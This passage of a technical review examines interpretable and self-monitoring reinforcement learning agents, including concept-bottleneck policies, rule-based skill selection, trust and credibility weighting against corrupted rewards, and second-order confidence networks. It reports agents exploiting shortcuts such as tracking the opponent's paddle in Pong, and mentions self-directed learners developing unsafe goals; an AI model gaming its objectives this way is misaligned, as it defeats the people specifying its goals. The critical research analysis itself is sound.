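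This method suits tasks in which good decisions are rewarded immediately. It compares the rewards of single steps, not returns, so it cannot recognise an action that lowers the reward now but raises it later. In the key-and-door task, every step before the goal earns −0.01, so the record would give the agent no reason to prefer fetching the key to pushing against the door. Choosing the action with the highest past reward can also favour one that was merely lucky, because a brief improvement in the radio channel may have caused the reward.

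The experiments don't show how much the logic contributes. A plain table of past measurements, actions and rewards could support the same kind of substitution, and the researchers don't compare SymbXRL with one. The clearest advantage of the statements is that an operator can read them and write restrictions in the same form.

### Named concepts and the Pong shortcut

LEGIBLE and SymbXRL both leave the network as it is and override some of its choices. Another approach builds the agent so that it can act only on named quantities. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because all information from the screen has to pass through the named concepts before it can affect the action. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, reprint policies from three such systems:

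- **SCoBots** identifies the objects on the screen, calculates their properties and the relations between them, and bases its actions on these. Its Pong policy is a decision tree with about 30 tests, such as how far the player's paddle is from the ball.
- **NUDGE** uses a trained neural network to guide the search for logical rules, then learns how much weight to give each rule. Its policy for the submarine game Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions in all. One of them is "if oxygen is low, go up".
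- **INSIGHT** calculates a score for each action from a formula. The inputs for Pong are the positions of the ball and both paddles over several frames, and one of the formulas has 26 terms.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball, as long as the opponent keeps behaving this way. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues, who developed SCoBots, discovered this shortcut by inspecting their agent. They corrected the shortcut by removing the opponent from the concepts the agent could use and retraining the agent, which then had to follow the ball.

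The tree that Emunds and colleagues reprint shows the shortcut. Five of its tests use the opponent's position or movement, including one of the first the agent applies. The INSIGHT formulas, from a different research group, look similar. Two of the five contain the opponent's position but not the ball's. In a third, which scores one of the downward moves, the largest weight on the opponent's position is 2.8, while no weight on the ball exceeds 0.15. If the positions are on similar scales, the opponent affects that score far more than the ball does.

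The tree, unlike a saliency map, shows an inspector which comparison the agent makes and what the agent does as a result. The inspector can then remove that comparison.

However, named inputs don't guarantee a sensible policy. One test in the SCoBots tree subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, which has no obvious meaning. Another checks how the opponent is moving but leads to the same action either way, so counting mentions of the opponent would overstate its influence.

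### Readable rules that choose among networks

These policies are long partly because they specify every movement. Emunds and colleagues use rules only for the larger decisions and leave the movements to neural networks. In their system, NEXUS, each network learns one skill, and a short program chooses which skill to use at every step. In Seaquest, where the player has to rescue divers while avoiding sharks and enemy submarines, the program is:

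1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill has its own reward, such as a bonus for picking up a diver. All the skills learn from every step, whichever one is in control. For example, if the submarine picks up a diver during a fight, the rescue network learns from it.

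The language model GPT-4o used the game's manual to draft the skills, most of the rewards and the program. The researchers then changed thresholds, reordered rules and simplified rewards. They also tested a version in which a network chooses the skill, and a mixed version in which a network chooses only among the skills that rules allow.

The table compares average results on Seaquest with and without enemies. None of the NEXUS agents trained on the version without enemies. PPO and PQN are standard ways of training a single network, and BlendRL combines NUDGE-style rules with a neural policy.

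| Agent | Score | Divers | Score, no enemies | Divers, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, network chooses | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

The single networks had learned mainly to shoot enemies, which earns points, so they scored nothing without enemies. The NEXUS program stops choosing "fight" as soon as a diver is available and no enemy is near. The version where a network chooses also has skill networks but still scored nothing without enemies, so the rules for choosing seem to explain the difference.

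The results for divers partly reflect the researchers' own choices, because they wrote diver rescue into both the skills and the rules, then used the number of divers to measure whether the agent pursued the game's real goal. The higher scores in the normal game are better evidence that the arrangement helps, since the game's scoring doesn't depend on which goals they chose.

The advantage also varies between games. In Kangaroo, removing all threats reduced the rule-based version's progress through the level from 84% to 52%. NUDGE and BlendRL did much better in that test, which Emunds and colleagues attribute to the detailed knowledge people had written into those systems.

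NEXUS gives a person direct control over priorities. They can make the submarine surface earlier by raising the oxygen threshold in one line of the program. They can't control how it surfaces in the same way, because a neural network determines that. Each skill is named after what the researchers rewarded, but its network may have learned something slightly different. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their comparison of four rules with NUDGE's 16 doesn't count the skill networks. Emunds and colleagues also haven't tested whether people understand the agents.

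### Building rules in or adding them later

The main argument for building rules into an agent is that changing a rule changes the agent. Deleting a branch from a tree extracted after training changes only a description of the agent, unless the tree replaces the network. Removing the opponent from a SCoBots agent's concepts guarantees that its decisions no longer depend on the opponent's paddle, provided the remaining concepts don't carry the same information.

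Because LEGIBLE adds rules after training, it can correct a network that somebody else trained, and it needs only a few useful rules, not a complete policy. The weakness remains in the network, though, and its effects return if someone switches the rules off. Tappler and colleagues hope to train the corrections into the network.

Building the rules in doesn't make the whole agent readable either. A network still has to find the objects on the screen, as in Garnelo and colleagues' agent, and it can make mistakes. Emunds and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by taking the objects' positions directly from the game. When they added errors, with a 10% chance of missing an object and random shifts in position, all the methods did significantly worse on Seaquest. The NEXUS agents lost much less performance if they had also trained with these errors. In Kangaroo, the errors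 improved the results, perhaps because they made the agents explore more during training. But that wouldn't explain why agents that faced the errors only after training also improved.

Someone also has to choose the concepts. Leaving some out can prevent shortcuts. For example, an agent without access to the score display can't rely on it, as the Amidar agent seemed to. But, as with extracted trees, the agent can't use anything the designer left out, and many shortcuts are still possible with the concepts that remain. Even when the concepts have names, someone has to notice that the agent is using the wrong ones. In the results that Emunds and colleagues collected, SCoBots scored 1,055 on Seaquest and 2,777 on Kangaroo, but zero on both games once the enemies were removed.

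## Regulating when and from what an agent learns

Most learning agents keep updating their policy whether or not their recent experience is reliable. An agent's old knowledge misleads it if someone moves the goal, and its new experience misleads it if the reward sensor breaks. A meta level can check for signs of either problem and change how the agent learns.

To regulate its learning, an agent has to monitor some signal, such as rewards that differ from its predictions or a policy that keeps changing direction. It then turns the signal into a judgement, which may be as simple as a count of surprises. Depending on the judgement, it can slow or stop the updates, give some experiences less weight, explore again, or discard the policy. It can also restore an earlier policy if it has saved one.

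### Noticing that the world has changed

A robot in a driving contest once ran into a fence that its sensors couldn't detect, and kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save its motors. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) use this case to argue that agents should have expectations about their own performance. A robot that expects to move when its motors run can detect that something is wrong when it stays still, even if its designers never anticipated a fence that its sensors would miss.

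The metacognitive loop has three steps: note an anomaly, assess it, and guide a response into place. An earlier essay, *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, proposed the loop as a remedy for brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail when conditions change.

Anderson and colleagues tested it on Q-learning, which stores a value for every action in every state and corrects it after each step:

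$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta,\qquad \delta=r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The temporal-difference error, $\delta$, is the difference between what the agent predicted and what it now has reason to expect.

The agent moved around an 8×8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners, restarting from a random square after each reward. After 10,000 steps the researchers abruptly changed the rewards, then let the agent continue for another 10,000. They tested 22 such changes, running each one 20 times. The learning rate was 0.5, and the agent took a random action on 5% of steps.

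Suppose one corner gives a reward of 10 and the other a reward of -10, and the two swap. The agent still heads for the first corner. If we ignore anything after the reward, one visit lowers the value of the last step from 10 to $10+0.5(-10-10)=0$. That is enough to deter the agent from taking that step again, but the values it learned for more distant squares still lead it towards the corner. It would enter the other corner only by chance, about once in 80 moves even from the square next to it.

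The simplest version of the loop discarded all the values and started again after three unexpected rewards in a row. This helped most after large changes but did harm after small ones. If rewards of 19 and 21 swap places, for example, the old policy is still nearly right, and relearning from scratch wastes time.

A more sensitive version also reacted when rewards took three times as long to arrive as expected, or when the average reward per step fell to 85% of its expected level. It detected large changes sooner, but it sometimes discarded three or four policies in a single run. Two other versions kept the policy and raised the share of random actions to 80%. One held it there for 2,000 steps, and the other lowered it gradually over the same period.

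The final version scored each anomaly for seriousness. A prize that became a penalty counted for up to four points, a long wait for a reward counted for two, and a small change in a reward counted for one. If three anomalies totalled more than seven points, the agent started again. Otherwise it explored more for a while, in proportion to the total. Three small anomalies, for example, raised the share of random actions from 5% to 35%.

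The table gives performance as a fraction of the best possible average reward.

| Response to three anomalies | All 10,000 steps after the change | Last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Start again, simple detection | 0.545 | not reported |
| Start again, sensitive detection | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Explore at 80% for 2,000 steps | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Explore at 80%, falling gradually | 0.526 | 0.66 |
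| Choose by seriousness | 0.567 | not reported |

Exploring gives the worst results over the whole period but the best results at the end, because the agent gives up early reward to learn where the rewards now are. How good a response looks therefore depends on how long the new conditions last.

The final version's average gain over ordinary Q-learning is only 7%, because many of the changes were small. The researchers designed each version after seeing how earlier ones handled the same 22 changes, so the hand-picked scores and thresholds might work less well on other changes.

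False alarms limit how much any such loop can help. Suppose the loop detects $D$ real changes and gains $V$ from each response, but also responds to $F$ false alarms and loses $I$ each time. It helps only when $DV>FI$. If a justified restart gains 600 points of reward and an unnecessary one loses 200, the loop breaks even at three false alarms per real change detected.

Ordinary Q-learning is a demanding comparison in one respect, because it never stops exploring and would eventually adapt without monitoring. Anderson and colleagues expect monitoring to matter more for systems that can't explore safely after deployment. They also mention Tsumori and Ozawa, whose agent kept its old policies and recalled one when a familiar environment returned. This avoids relearning only when the agent has seen the new conditions before.

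### A trust score for the learning process

A noisy reward is a different problem from a moved one because restarting doesn't remove the noise. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead slows the agent's learning when it appears unstable and speeds it up again later. The paper's "self-doubt" is a number computed from the training process.

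The signal is the variance of recent temporal-difference errors, $v_t=\text{Var}(\{\delta\})$. A high variance means that the network's value predictions are off by very different amounts from one moment to the next. The meta level compares each reading with a running average, $\bar v$, and adjusts a trust score $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau_t=\begin{cases}\min(1,\ \tau_{t-1}+0.02)&\text{if } v_t<\bar v_t\\ \max(0,\ \tau_{t-1}-0.05)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

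Trust therefore falls faster than it rises. The table shows six updates, starting from a trust of 0.80 and a running average of 5. Each new reading has a weight of 20% in the average, a figure chosen for this example.

| Update | Variance | Running average before the update | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 20 | 7.8 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.3 | 0.67 |
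| 5 | 12 | 12.2 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.2 | 0.71 |

The three bad readings lower trust by 0.15, and it takes eight good ones to recover that. At updates 5 and 6, trust is rising even though the variance is still three times what it was at the start, because the score only measures whether learning has become steadier than it was recently.

The rule can also lower trust when learning is stable, which the paper doesn't discuss. If half the readings are above their average and half below, trust changes by $(0.02-0.05)/2=-0.015$ per update on average, so it falls from 1 to 0 in about 67 updates. Trust avoids this drift only if more than 71% of readings are below the average. Occasional spikes can raise the average enough that most readings fall below it, so the drift may be weaker in practice.

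Trust then sets the learning rate, $\alpha_t=\alpha_0 c_t$, where $c_t$ is a function of $\tau_t$ that the paper doesn't specify. When trust is below a threshold, $c_t$ can't exceed 1, so the meta level can reduce the normal learning rate but not increase it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as deciding whether to learn at all, but the rule doesn't require updates to stop.

They tested the method on the simulated half-cheetah robot, training with PPO for 120,000 steps. On half the steps, they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the reward. All the agents in the main comparison gave less weight to experiences with highly variable errors, a standard defence against noise. The table includes results from two further comparisons. A run counted as a failure if its return was still consistently below zero at the end.

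| Agent | Mean return | Worst run | Failed runs out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −6.30 | −15.90 | 4 |
| PPO, learning rate falls on a schedule | 13.41 | −5.82 | 2 |
| PPO, learning rate adapts to the gradients | 29.50 | −6.81 | 2 |
| PPO, changes to value estimates limited | 41.69 | −20.30 | 2 |
| Trust can fall but not recover | −43.91 | −242.04 | 3 |
| Trust rises and falls by 0.03 | 29.61 | −10.00 | 2 |
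| Full method | 61.59 | −26.29 | 1 |

The full method has the highest mean return, but the evidence for it is weak. Its "50% reduction" in failures compared with the adaptive learning rate means that one run failed instead of two. Its 32-point lead in mean return is smaller than the standard error of that difference, about 53. The researchers present the method mainly as protection against bad outcomes, but its worst run was worse than that of every other agent except the one without recovery.

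Fully trained networks score in the thousands on half-cheetah tasks, so none of these agents learned to run well. In a failed training run, the agent may therefore never have begun to learn, rather than collapsing late in training as the researchers suggest.

In another test with constant noise, the trust mechanism lowered the mean return from 127.41 to 88.52 and increased the number of failed runs from one to two. When the share of corrupted rewards rose from 20% to 60% during training, the mechanism improved the worst run from −41.69 to −0.04 but barely changed the mean. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is a safety device that reduces performance in calm conditions. That is reasonable, but the tests are too small to establish it. The agent without the mechanism scored 127.41 in the constant-noise test, while plain PPO scored −6.30 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't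 explain the difference.

The comparison of update speeds also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues report that trust got stuck near zero when it rose and fell by the same amount, and that unequal steps prevented this. But given the same readings, the unequal rule adds less or subtracts more at every update, so its trust can never be higher than the equal rule's. The two agents' readings may have diverged during training, but then something other than the unequal rule's supposed resistance to getting stuck explains the result.

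### Weighting each experience

A single trust score slows learning from everything, including the honest half of the rewards. In a second paper from the same lead researcher, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, give each experience its own weight. If $L(u)$ is the loss for an experience $u$, learning from it changes the network's weights, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta=-\alpha\,w(u)\,\nabla_\theta L(u)$$

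Here $\alpha$ is again the learning rate, and $w(u)$ is the experience's estimated credibility, between 0 and 1. Suppose an uncorrupted experience would move one of the network's weights by +0.10 and a corrupted one would move it by −0.10. Without the credibility factor, the two changes cancel out. With credibilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the weight moves by $0.09-0.02=+0.07$, most of the uncorrupted experience's +0.10.

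The agent receives no labels showing which rewards are corrupted, so it estimates each experience's credibility from its own learning. It records how much its policy changes, whether it keeps preferring the same action in a state, and how much its uncertainty about the action fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, a statistical model sorts these records into a "stable" and an "unstable" cluster. The agent weights each experience by the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster.

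The approach assumes that corrupted feedback destabilizes the policy more than uncorrupted feedback does. But when an agent in the key-and-door task first reaches the goal, even an uncorrupted reward should change its policy a great deal. A method that gives less weight to experience when learning is unstable might therefore discount the most useful experience the agent has had.

Zhang and colleagues tested the weights on the half-cheetah for 300,000 steps:

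| Corruption | Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of rewards, anywhere | PPO | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| | With weights, policy change only | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
| | With weights, policy change and uncertainty | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |
| Only in certain states | PPO | 1,054.0 | 181.6 | not reported |
| | With weights | 1,914.3 | 158.4 | not reported |

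In the first test, the researchers replaced 30% of the rewards with random values. This is closer to noise than to the systematically misleading rewards they describe. If the random values average $m$, a true reward $r$ becomes $0.7r+0.3m$ on average. Half-cheetah episodes all have the same length, so this change doesn't affect which policy is best. The weights raised the mean by only 6% but improved the worst case much more. Using policy change alone gave the best worst case, so the additional signal isn't clearly an advantage.

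Corrupting rewards only in certain states is a better test, because it can make those states look better or worse than they are. The weights raised the mean by 82% in this test, a gain several times the reported spread. This is the strongest result in either paper, but the researchers compared the weights only with plain PPO. A comparison with another method for handling noisy rewards would have made the result stronger.

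Average trust fell when the corruption began, levelled off, and rose after the corruption ended. With unbiased noise, it settled at a moderate to high level. The method is supposed to give corrupted experiences lower weights than uncorrupted ones from the same period, but these averages don't show whether it did.

### When the learner is confidently wrong

Zhang and colleagues are most concerned about a learner that forms false beliefs about the world and shows no sign of trouble. For example, an agent might choose between two levers whose true rewards are 1 and 0.5. Early in training, a faulty meter shows 0 for the first lever, so the agent settles on the second. It predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives 0.5 every time. Even after someone repairs the meter, an agent that no longer explores won't learn that the first lever gives a higher reward.

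Several defences fail here. Limiting the size of updates doesn't help, because the updates are already close to zero. The trust score based on prediction errors would stay high, since the errors hardly vary. The metacognitive loop wouldn't react either, because every reward matches the agent's expectations. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a system can't detect an improvement in a part of the environment that it avoids.

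Monitoring an agent's internal signals also cannot detect every fault in its rewards. Suppose the rewards are accurate in one world, and in another a consistent fault produces exactly the same rewards. The agent would have the same experiences, make the same updates and have the same internal signals in both, so nothing computed from those signals could distinguish the two worlds. Internal monitoring can therefore detect faulty feedback only if the fault leaves some irregularity or the agent has other knowledge to compare the feedback with. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this, saying that they don't claim their signals would suffice against a deliberate, adaptive deceiver.

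Their experiments don't clearly demonstrate the failure. In one simulation, the learner without credibility weights keeps oscillating around the true value instead of converging confidently. In another test, they reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Trust was low at first and recovered after the rewards returned to normal, but they don't report whether the agent ended up with a better policy.

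In a third experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify digits, labelling every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6 for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. With correct labels, the network later reached about 98% accuracy. Its predictive entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the ten digits, fell during the mislabelled phase and stayed low afterwards. The researchers call this epistemic lock-in and conclude that the network's beliefs did not recover along with its performance.

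One would expect low entropy from a network that is confident and right 98% of the time. To show lock-in, the researchers would need to compare this network with one trained on correct labels throughout, and they report no such comparison. They also found that entropy distinguished early from late training steps fairly well, with a score of 0.81 where 0.5 is chance, but entropy usually falls during training anyway. The experiment monitors the network but doesn't use the signal to correct it.

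### Adaptive control under a new name?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that their method differs from an adaptive learning rate because it governs whether an agent may learn, rather than making learning more efficient. They anticipate the objection that "metacognition" is only a flattering name for adaptive control, in which engineers have long built controllers that adjust their own settings while they run.

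Their method multiplies the learning rate by a number that depends on recent errors. Mathematically, this makes it an adaptive learning rate, whatever its purpose, which supports the sceptic's view. They themselves compare it to the supervisory layers of industrial control systems. The remaining, empirical question is whether this way of adapting works better than the alternatives.

The simplest alternative is a learning-rate schedule, which slows learning according to a plan fixed in advance, without monitoring anything. Trust may drift downwards even when learning is stable, so the trust mechanism might work partly by slowing learning over time, as a schedule does. Researchers could test this by recording the learning rates from one run and replaying them in another, where the slowdowns would be unrelated to the agent's own errors. If the second agent did equally well, the monitoring would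 be irrelevant. The schedule that the researchers did test has a different shape, so it doesn't answer this question.

They also declined to remove or replace the stability signal, arguing that nothing meaningful would be left of the method. But they could have kept the trust rule and given it random readings, or the gradient statistics that the rival adaptive method uses. The comparison with that method changes both the signal and the rule, so it can't show which of them matters.

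Robust reinforcement learning tries to limit the damage from unreliable feedback, for example by giving suspicious samples less weight. Credibility weighting is one such method, and it rests on the assumption that changes in the policy reveal which samples to suspect. Shuffling the weights among the experiences would test this assumption, because the agent would discount the same total amount of experience but without using policy changes to choose which parts.

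In meta-learning, a second learning process tunes the first, for example by measuring how a change in the learning rate affects later returns. This is more flexible than the trust mechanism, whose step sizes the researchers set by hand. But it depends on a reliable measure of success, so a corrupted reward would also corrupt the tuning.

The metacognitive loop is the best evidence against the sceptic's view, because it chooses between different kinds of response. Choosing a response by how serious the problem was scored 0.567, compared with 0.546 for always restarting and 0.526 for always exploring with a gradual return to normal. This suggests that the assessment step is useful in itself. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the final version also waited 2,000 steps after each response before reacting again, which would reduce false alarms without any assessment. An engineer could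 still call the whole arrangement adaptive control, but the name matters little if the parts are useful.

### Who should design the meta level

In all three systems, people chose what to monitor and how to respond. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that such fixed designs will eventually limit agents. They write about agents built on large language models that improve themselves with little human help, but their distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic metacognition applies more widely. Metacognition is extrinsic if a fixed mechanism designed by people controls the learning, and intrinsic if the agent evaluates and adapts how it learns. Since people build every agent, the distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

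They give two reasons why fixed loops stop working. First, tasks change, and a loop that suits one kind of task may not suit another. For example, a program that improves its mathematics by training on its own correct answers needs a way to recognise a correct answer, which many tasks don't provide. Second, the agent changes, and as it gets better at solving problems, it may produce answers that its fixed checking procedure can no longer judge.

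Their main example of a partly intrinsic agent is Voyager, which plays Minecraft using a language model. It keeps a library of skills written as Python functions, assesses what it can already do, and chooses what to learn next. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But it acquires every skill the same way and never revises that method. The table compares it with the systems above.

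| System | What it monitors | What it can change | What the designers left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive loop | Rewards and the time between them | Exploration, or the whole policy | The expected values |
| Trust score | Variance of prediction errors | Learning rate | The running average |
| Credibility weights | Stability of the policy | Weight of each experience | The line between stable and unstable |
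| Voyager | Its skills and possible tasks | What it learns next | The choice of tasks |

The first three are extrinsic by this standard. They adapt their estimates to the agent's experience, but experience never changes what they monitor or which responses are available to them. Cox, Oates and Perlis later criticised the metacognitive loop, which Oates and Perlis had helped develop, for not accounting for many known kinds of metacognition.

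Voyager's success is only modest evidence that agents need intrinsic metacognition. Its language model probably already contained a lot of information about Minecraft, so it may simply have been better at designing a curriculum. Liu and van der Schaar describe their case studies as preliminary and say their hypothesis needs systematic testing.

If an agent's meta level learns to judge feedback from that same feedback, a faulty reward can lead it to trust that reward. A fixed meta level avoids this problem, and people can at least inspect its threshold. Liu and van der Schaar recognise that agents in full control of their learning could develop unsafe behaviour or goals that people don't share, so they favour dividing control. For example, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

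Voyager is the only system in the table that monitors knowledge in a form people can read. The others regulate learning using numbers such as rewards, errors and measures of policy change, and none of them uses rules extracted from the agent's network. Anderson and colleagues describe a dialogue system in which the same loop works with explicit statements. When a user asks it to send "the Metro" to Boston, the system detects that the word is unfamiliar and asks what it means.

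Extracted rules could give a reinforcement learning agent some of that precision. Suppose someone changes the lock in the key-and-door task, so that the agent must now push the door instead of opening it. A loop that monitors rewards would detect a long wait for reward and might discard everything the agent has learned. If the agent kept a success count for each rule, as CLARION does, it would find that "go to the key" and "go to the door" still work and that only "open the door" fails. It could then explore at the door and keep the rest of its policy. Anderson and colleagues suggest erasing selected parts of a policy, but they didn't test this, and the agent would need a way to identify the faulty part.

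## Learning to judge one's own decisions

The metacognitive loop and the trust score monitor learning over many steps, so neither shows whether a particular decision is right. An agent that could identify its doubtful decisions could ask for help with those and act alone on the rest. It would need to express its confidence in each decision, usually as a number, though language models can also do so in words.

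### Scoring confidence

Suppose an agent makes four decisions. Its confidence is 0.9 and 0.6 in the two correct decisions, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the two wrong ones.

Calibration compares an agent's confidence with how often it is right. A calibrated agent is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Four decisions are too few to check each confidence level separately, but the agent's average confidence across them is 0.625 and it is right only half the time, so it is overconfident.

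Sensitivity measures how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. To calculate it, pair every right decision with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

| Right decision | Wrong decision | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the sensitivity is 0.75. Ties count as half, and the sensitivity is about 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to success.

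The two measures are largely independent. If the agent always reported 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated on these decisions, but its sensitivity would be only 0.5. If it halved all its original confidences, its sensitivity would still be 0.75, but it would now be underconfident.

The quadratic score combines both. It equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The four decisions score $1-(0.01+0.16+0.49+0.09)/4\approx0.81$. However, this score also rises with skill at the task. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 scores about 0.95, although its confidence doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones.

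### A second network that bets on the first

One way to produce a confidence is to train a second network to judge the first. The idea comes from research on consciousness. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* explains that higher-order theories hold that people are conscious of a perception only if they also represent themselves as having it. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans applied this to implicit learning. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* summarises his account, in which one system gradually improves at a task, and a second takes the first's states as input and learns to recognise what the first has learned.

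Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Cleeremans built networks of this kind in *Know Thyself* (2010). They simulated a gambling task, the learning of artificial grammars, and blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they can't see. After the first network answered, the second placed a high or low bet on whether the answer was correct. The second network's judgements improved gradually as the first network learned.

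*Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025), a master's thesis from Montréal, extends this design to reinforcement learning under the name MAPS. In the perceptual tasks, the first network receives a pattern $x$ and tries to reproduce it as $\hat{x}$. The second network receives the difference, $x-\hat{x}$, and converts it into scores for a high and a low bet. Except in the grammar task, learning to bet also adjusts the first network's weights, so it can change how well that network performs.

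MAPS also uses a cascade model, in which the first network's activations build up over 50 rounds:

$$a_t=\alpha u+(1-\alpha)a_{t-1},\qquad \alpha=0.02$$

Here $u$ is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs. If $u$ stays fixed, an activation that starts at zero reaches $1-0.98^{50}\approx64\%$ of $u$. Vargas Mazuera expected this gradual build-up to give the second network better information. The table shows average accuracy over 500 runs.

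| Task | What was measured | Neither addition | Cascade only | Second network only | Both (MAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Answers | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Bets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Grammar, longer training | Answers | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | Bets | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Grammar, shorter training | Answers | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | Bets | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

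In the blindsight task and the shorter grammar task, most of the improvement in the answers comes from the cascade. Contrary to the hypothesis, the cascade doesn't improve the second network's bets.

The low starting accuracy of 0.14 exaggerates the improvement in betting. With only two possible bets, making the opposite bet every time would be right 86% of the time, which is better than MAPS. The version without a trained second network may have made the same bet almost every time, in which case the trained network could have reached 0.82 largely by learning which bet usually wins. Sensitivity, unlike accuracy, would show whether it also distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

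### MAPS in games

In a game, the right action is usually unknown, so the second network needs another training target. MAPS trains it to bet high when the latest reward is above a moving average of recent rewards. When each step earns either 0 or 1, this amounts to predicting whether the step earns a point.

This is a poor substitute for judging decisions. In the key-and-door task, the target would be "high" only for the step that reaches the goal, and "low" even when the agent correctly picks up the key.

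Vargas Mazuera tested MAPS on five simplified Atari games from MinAtar and four multi-agent tasks from DeepMind's Melting Pot. The table shows rewards averaged over three training runs. The Atari rewards come from test episodes and the multi-agent rewards from training.

| Task | Neither addition | Cascade only | Second network only | Both (MAPS) | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 3.06 | 0.63 |
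| Asterix | 2.49 | 1.59 | 5.48 | 4.54 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | 6.10 | 6.84 | 6.22 | 8.07 | 11.67 |
| Space Invaders | 19.71 | 29.62 | 20.95 | 26.80 | 59.26 |
| Freeway | 29.03 | 32.57 | 25.00 | 34.20 | 0.17 |
| Harvest Partnership | 29.21 | 27.15 | 29.03 | 34.52 | 24.58 |
| Harvest Closed | 19.52 | 26.05 | 19.15 | 25.21 | 39.39 |
| Chemistry | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| Territory Inside Out | 57.94 | 41.98 | 54.04 | 48.47 | 101.99 |

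Seaquest provides the strongest support for combining the second network with the cascade, since neither helped alone there. In Space Invaders and Harvest Closed, the cascade alone did slightly better than MAPS. The second network alone made almost no difference in either Harvest task.

The thesis claims that MAPS outperforms the actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together, in all five Atari games. But the actor-critic earned more in Breakout and more than twice as much in Space Invaders. The claim relies on T-scores, which divide each method's gain over the plain agent by the variation between runs. A small, consistent gain can therefore have a higher T-score than a much larger but more variable one.

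The cascade results in the Atari games are also puzzling. According to the thesis's equations, activations in these agents start at their full value instead of zero. If the screen doesn't change during the 50 rounds, each round averages that value with itself, so the cascade should have no effect. Either the code does something the equations leave out, or the differences between agents with and without the cascade are due to chance. With only three runs each, chance differences can be large. MAPS also took about ten times as long to train as the plain agent.

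In the multi-agent experiments, MAPS helped in both Harvest tasks, made no clear difference in Chemistry and did worse than the plain agent in Territory Inside Out. An earlier paper on MAPS, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), reported strong performance in Territory Inside Out, but the thesis's figures don't support that claim. Vargas Mazuera calls the multi-agent results preliminary because training lasted only 300,000 steps.

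The thesis also tests whether a second network helps an agent remember old games while it learns new ones. During training on a new game, a frozen copy of the previous network acts as a teacher, and the agent is penalized if its weights or activations move too far from the copy's. After learning one new game, agents with a second network kept an average of 45.1% of their earlier reward, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points and a best result of 84.2%. After two or more new games, performance on the old ones fell to about the level of random play.

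These figures are probably optimistic, because Vargas Mazuera chose the strength of the penalties by searching for the settings that preserved the most reward. The plain agent, trained with the same penalties, mostly did no better than random play, so the second network may help a little, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

None of these results show that better self-judgement caused the gains. Predicting rewards could improve the first network's features even if the bets were useless, and the results for the games don't include betting accuracy. Training the second network on shuffled targets would help separate the two explanations.

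### Estimating how much control one has

An agent can also monitor whether its choices have any effect. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, give the example of a tennis player who keeps missing serves. More practice will help if the player's technique is poor, but not if the cause is the wind.

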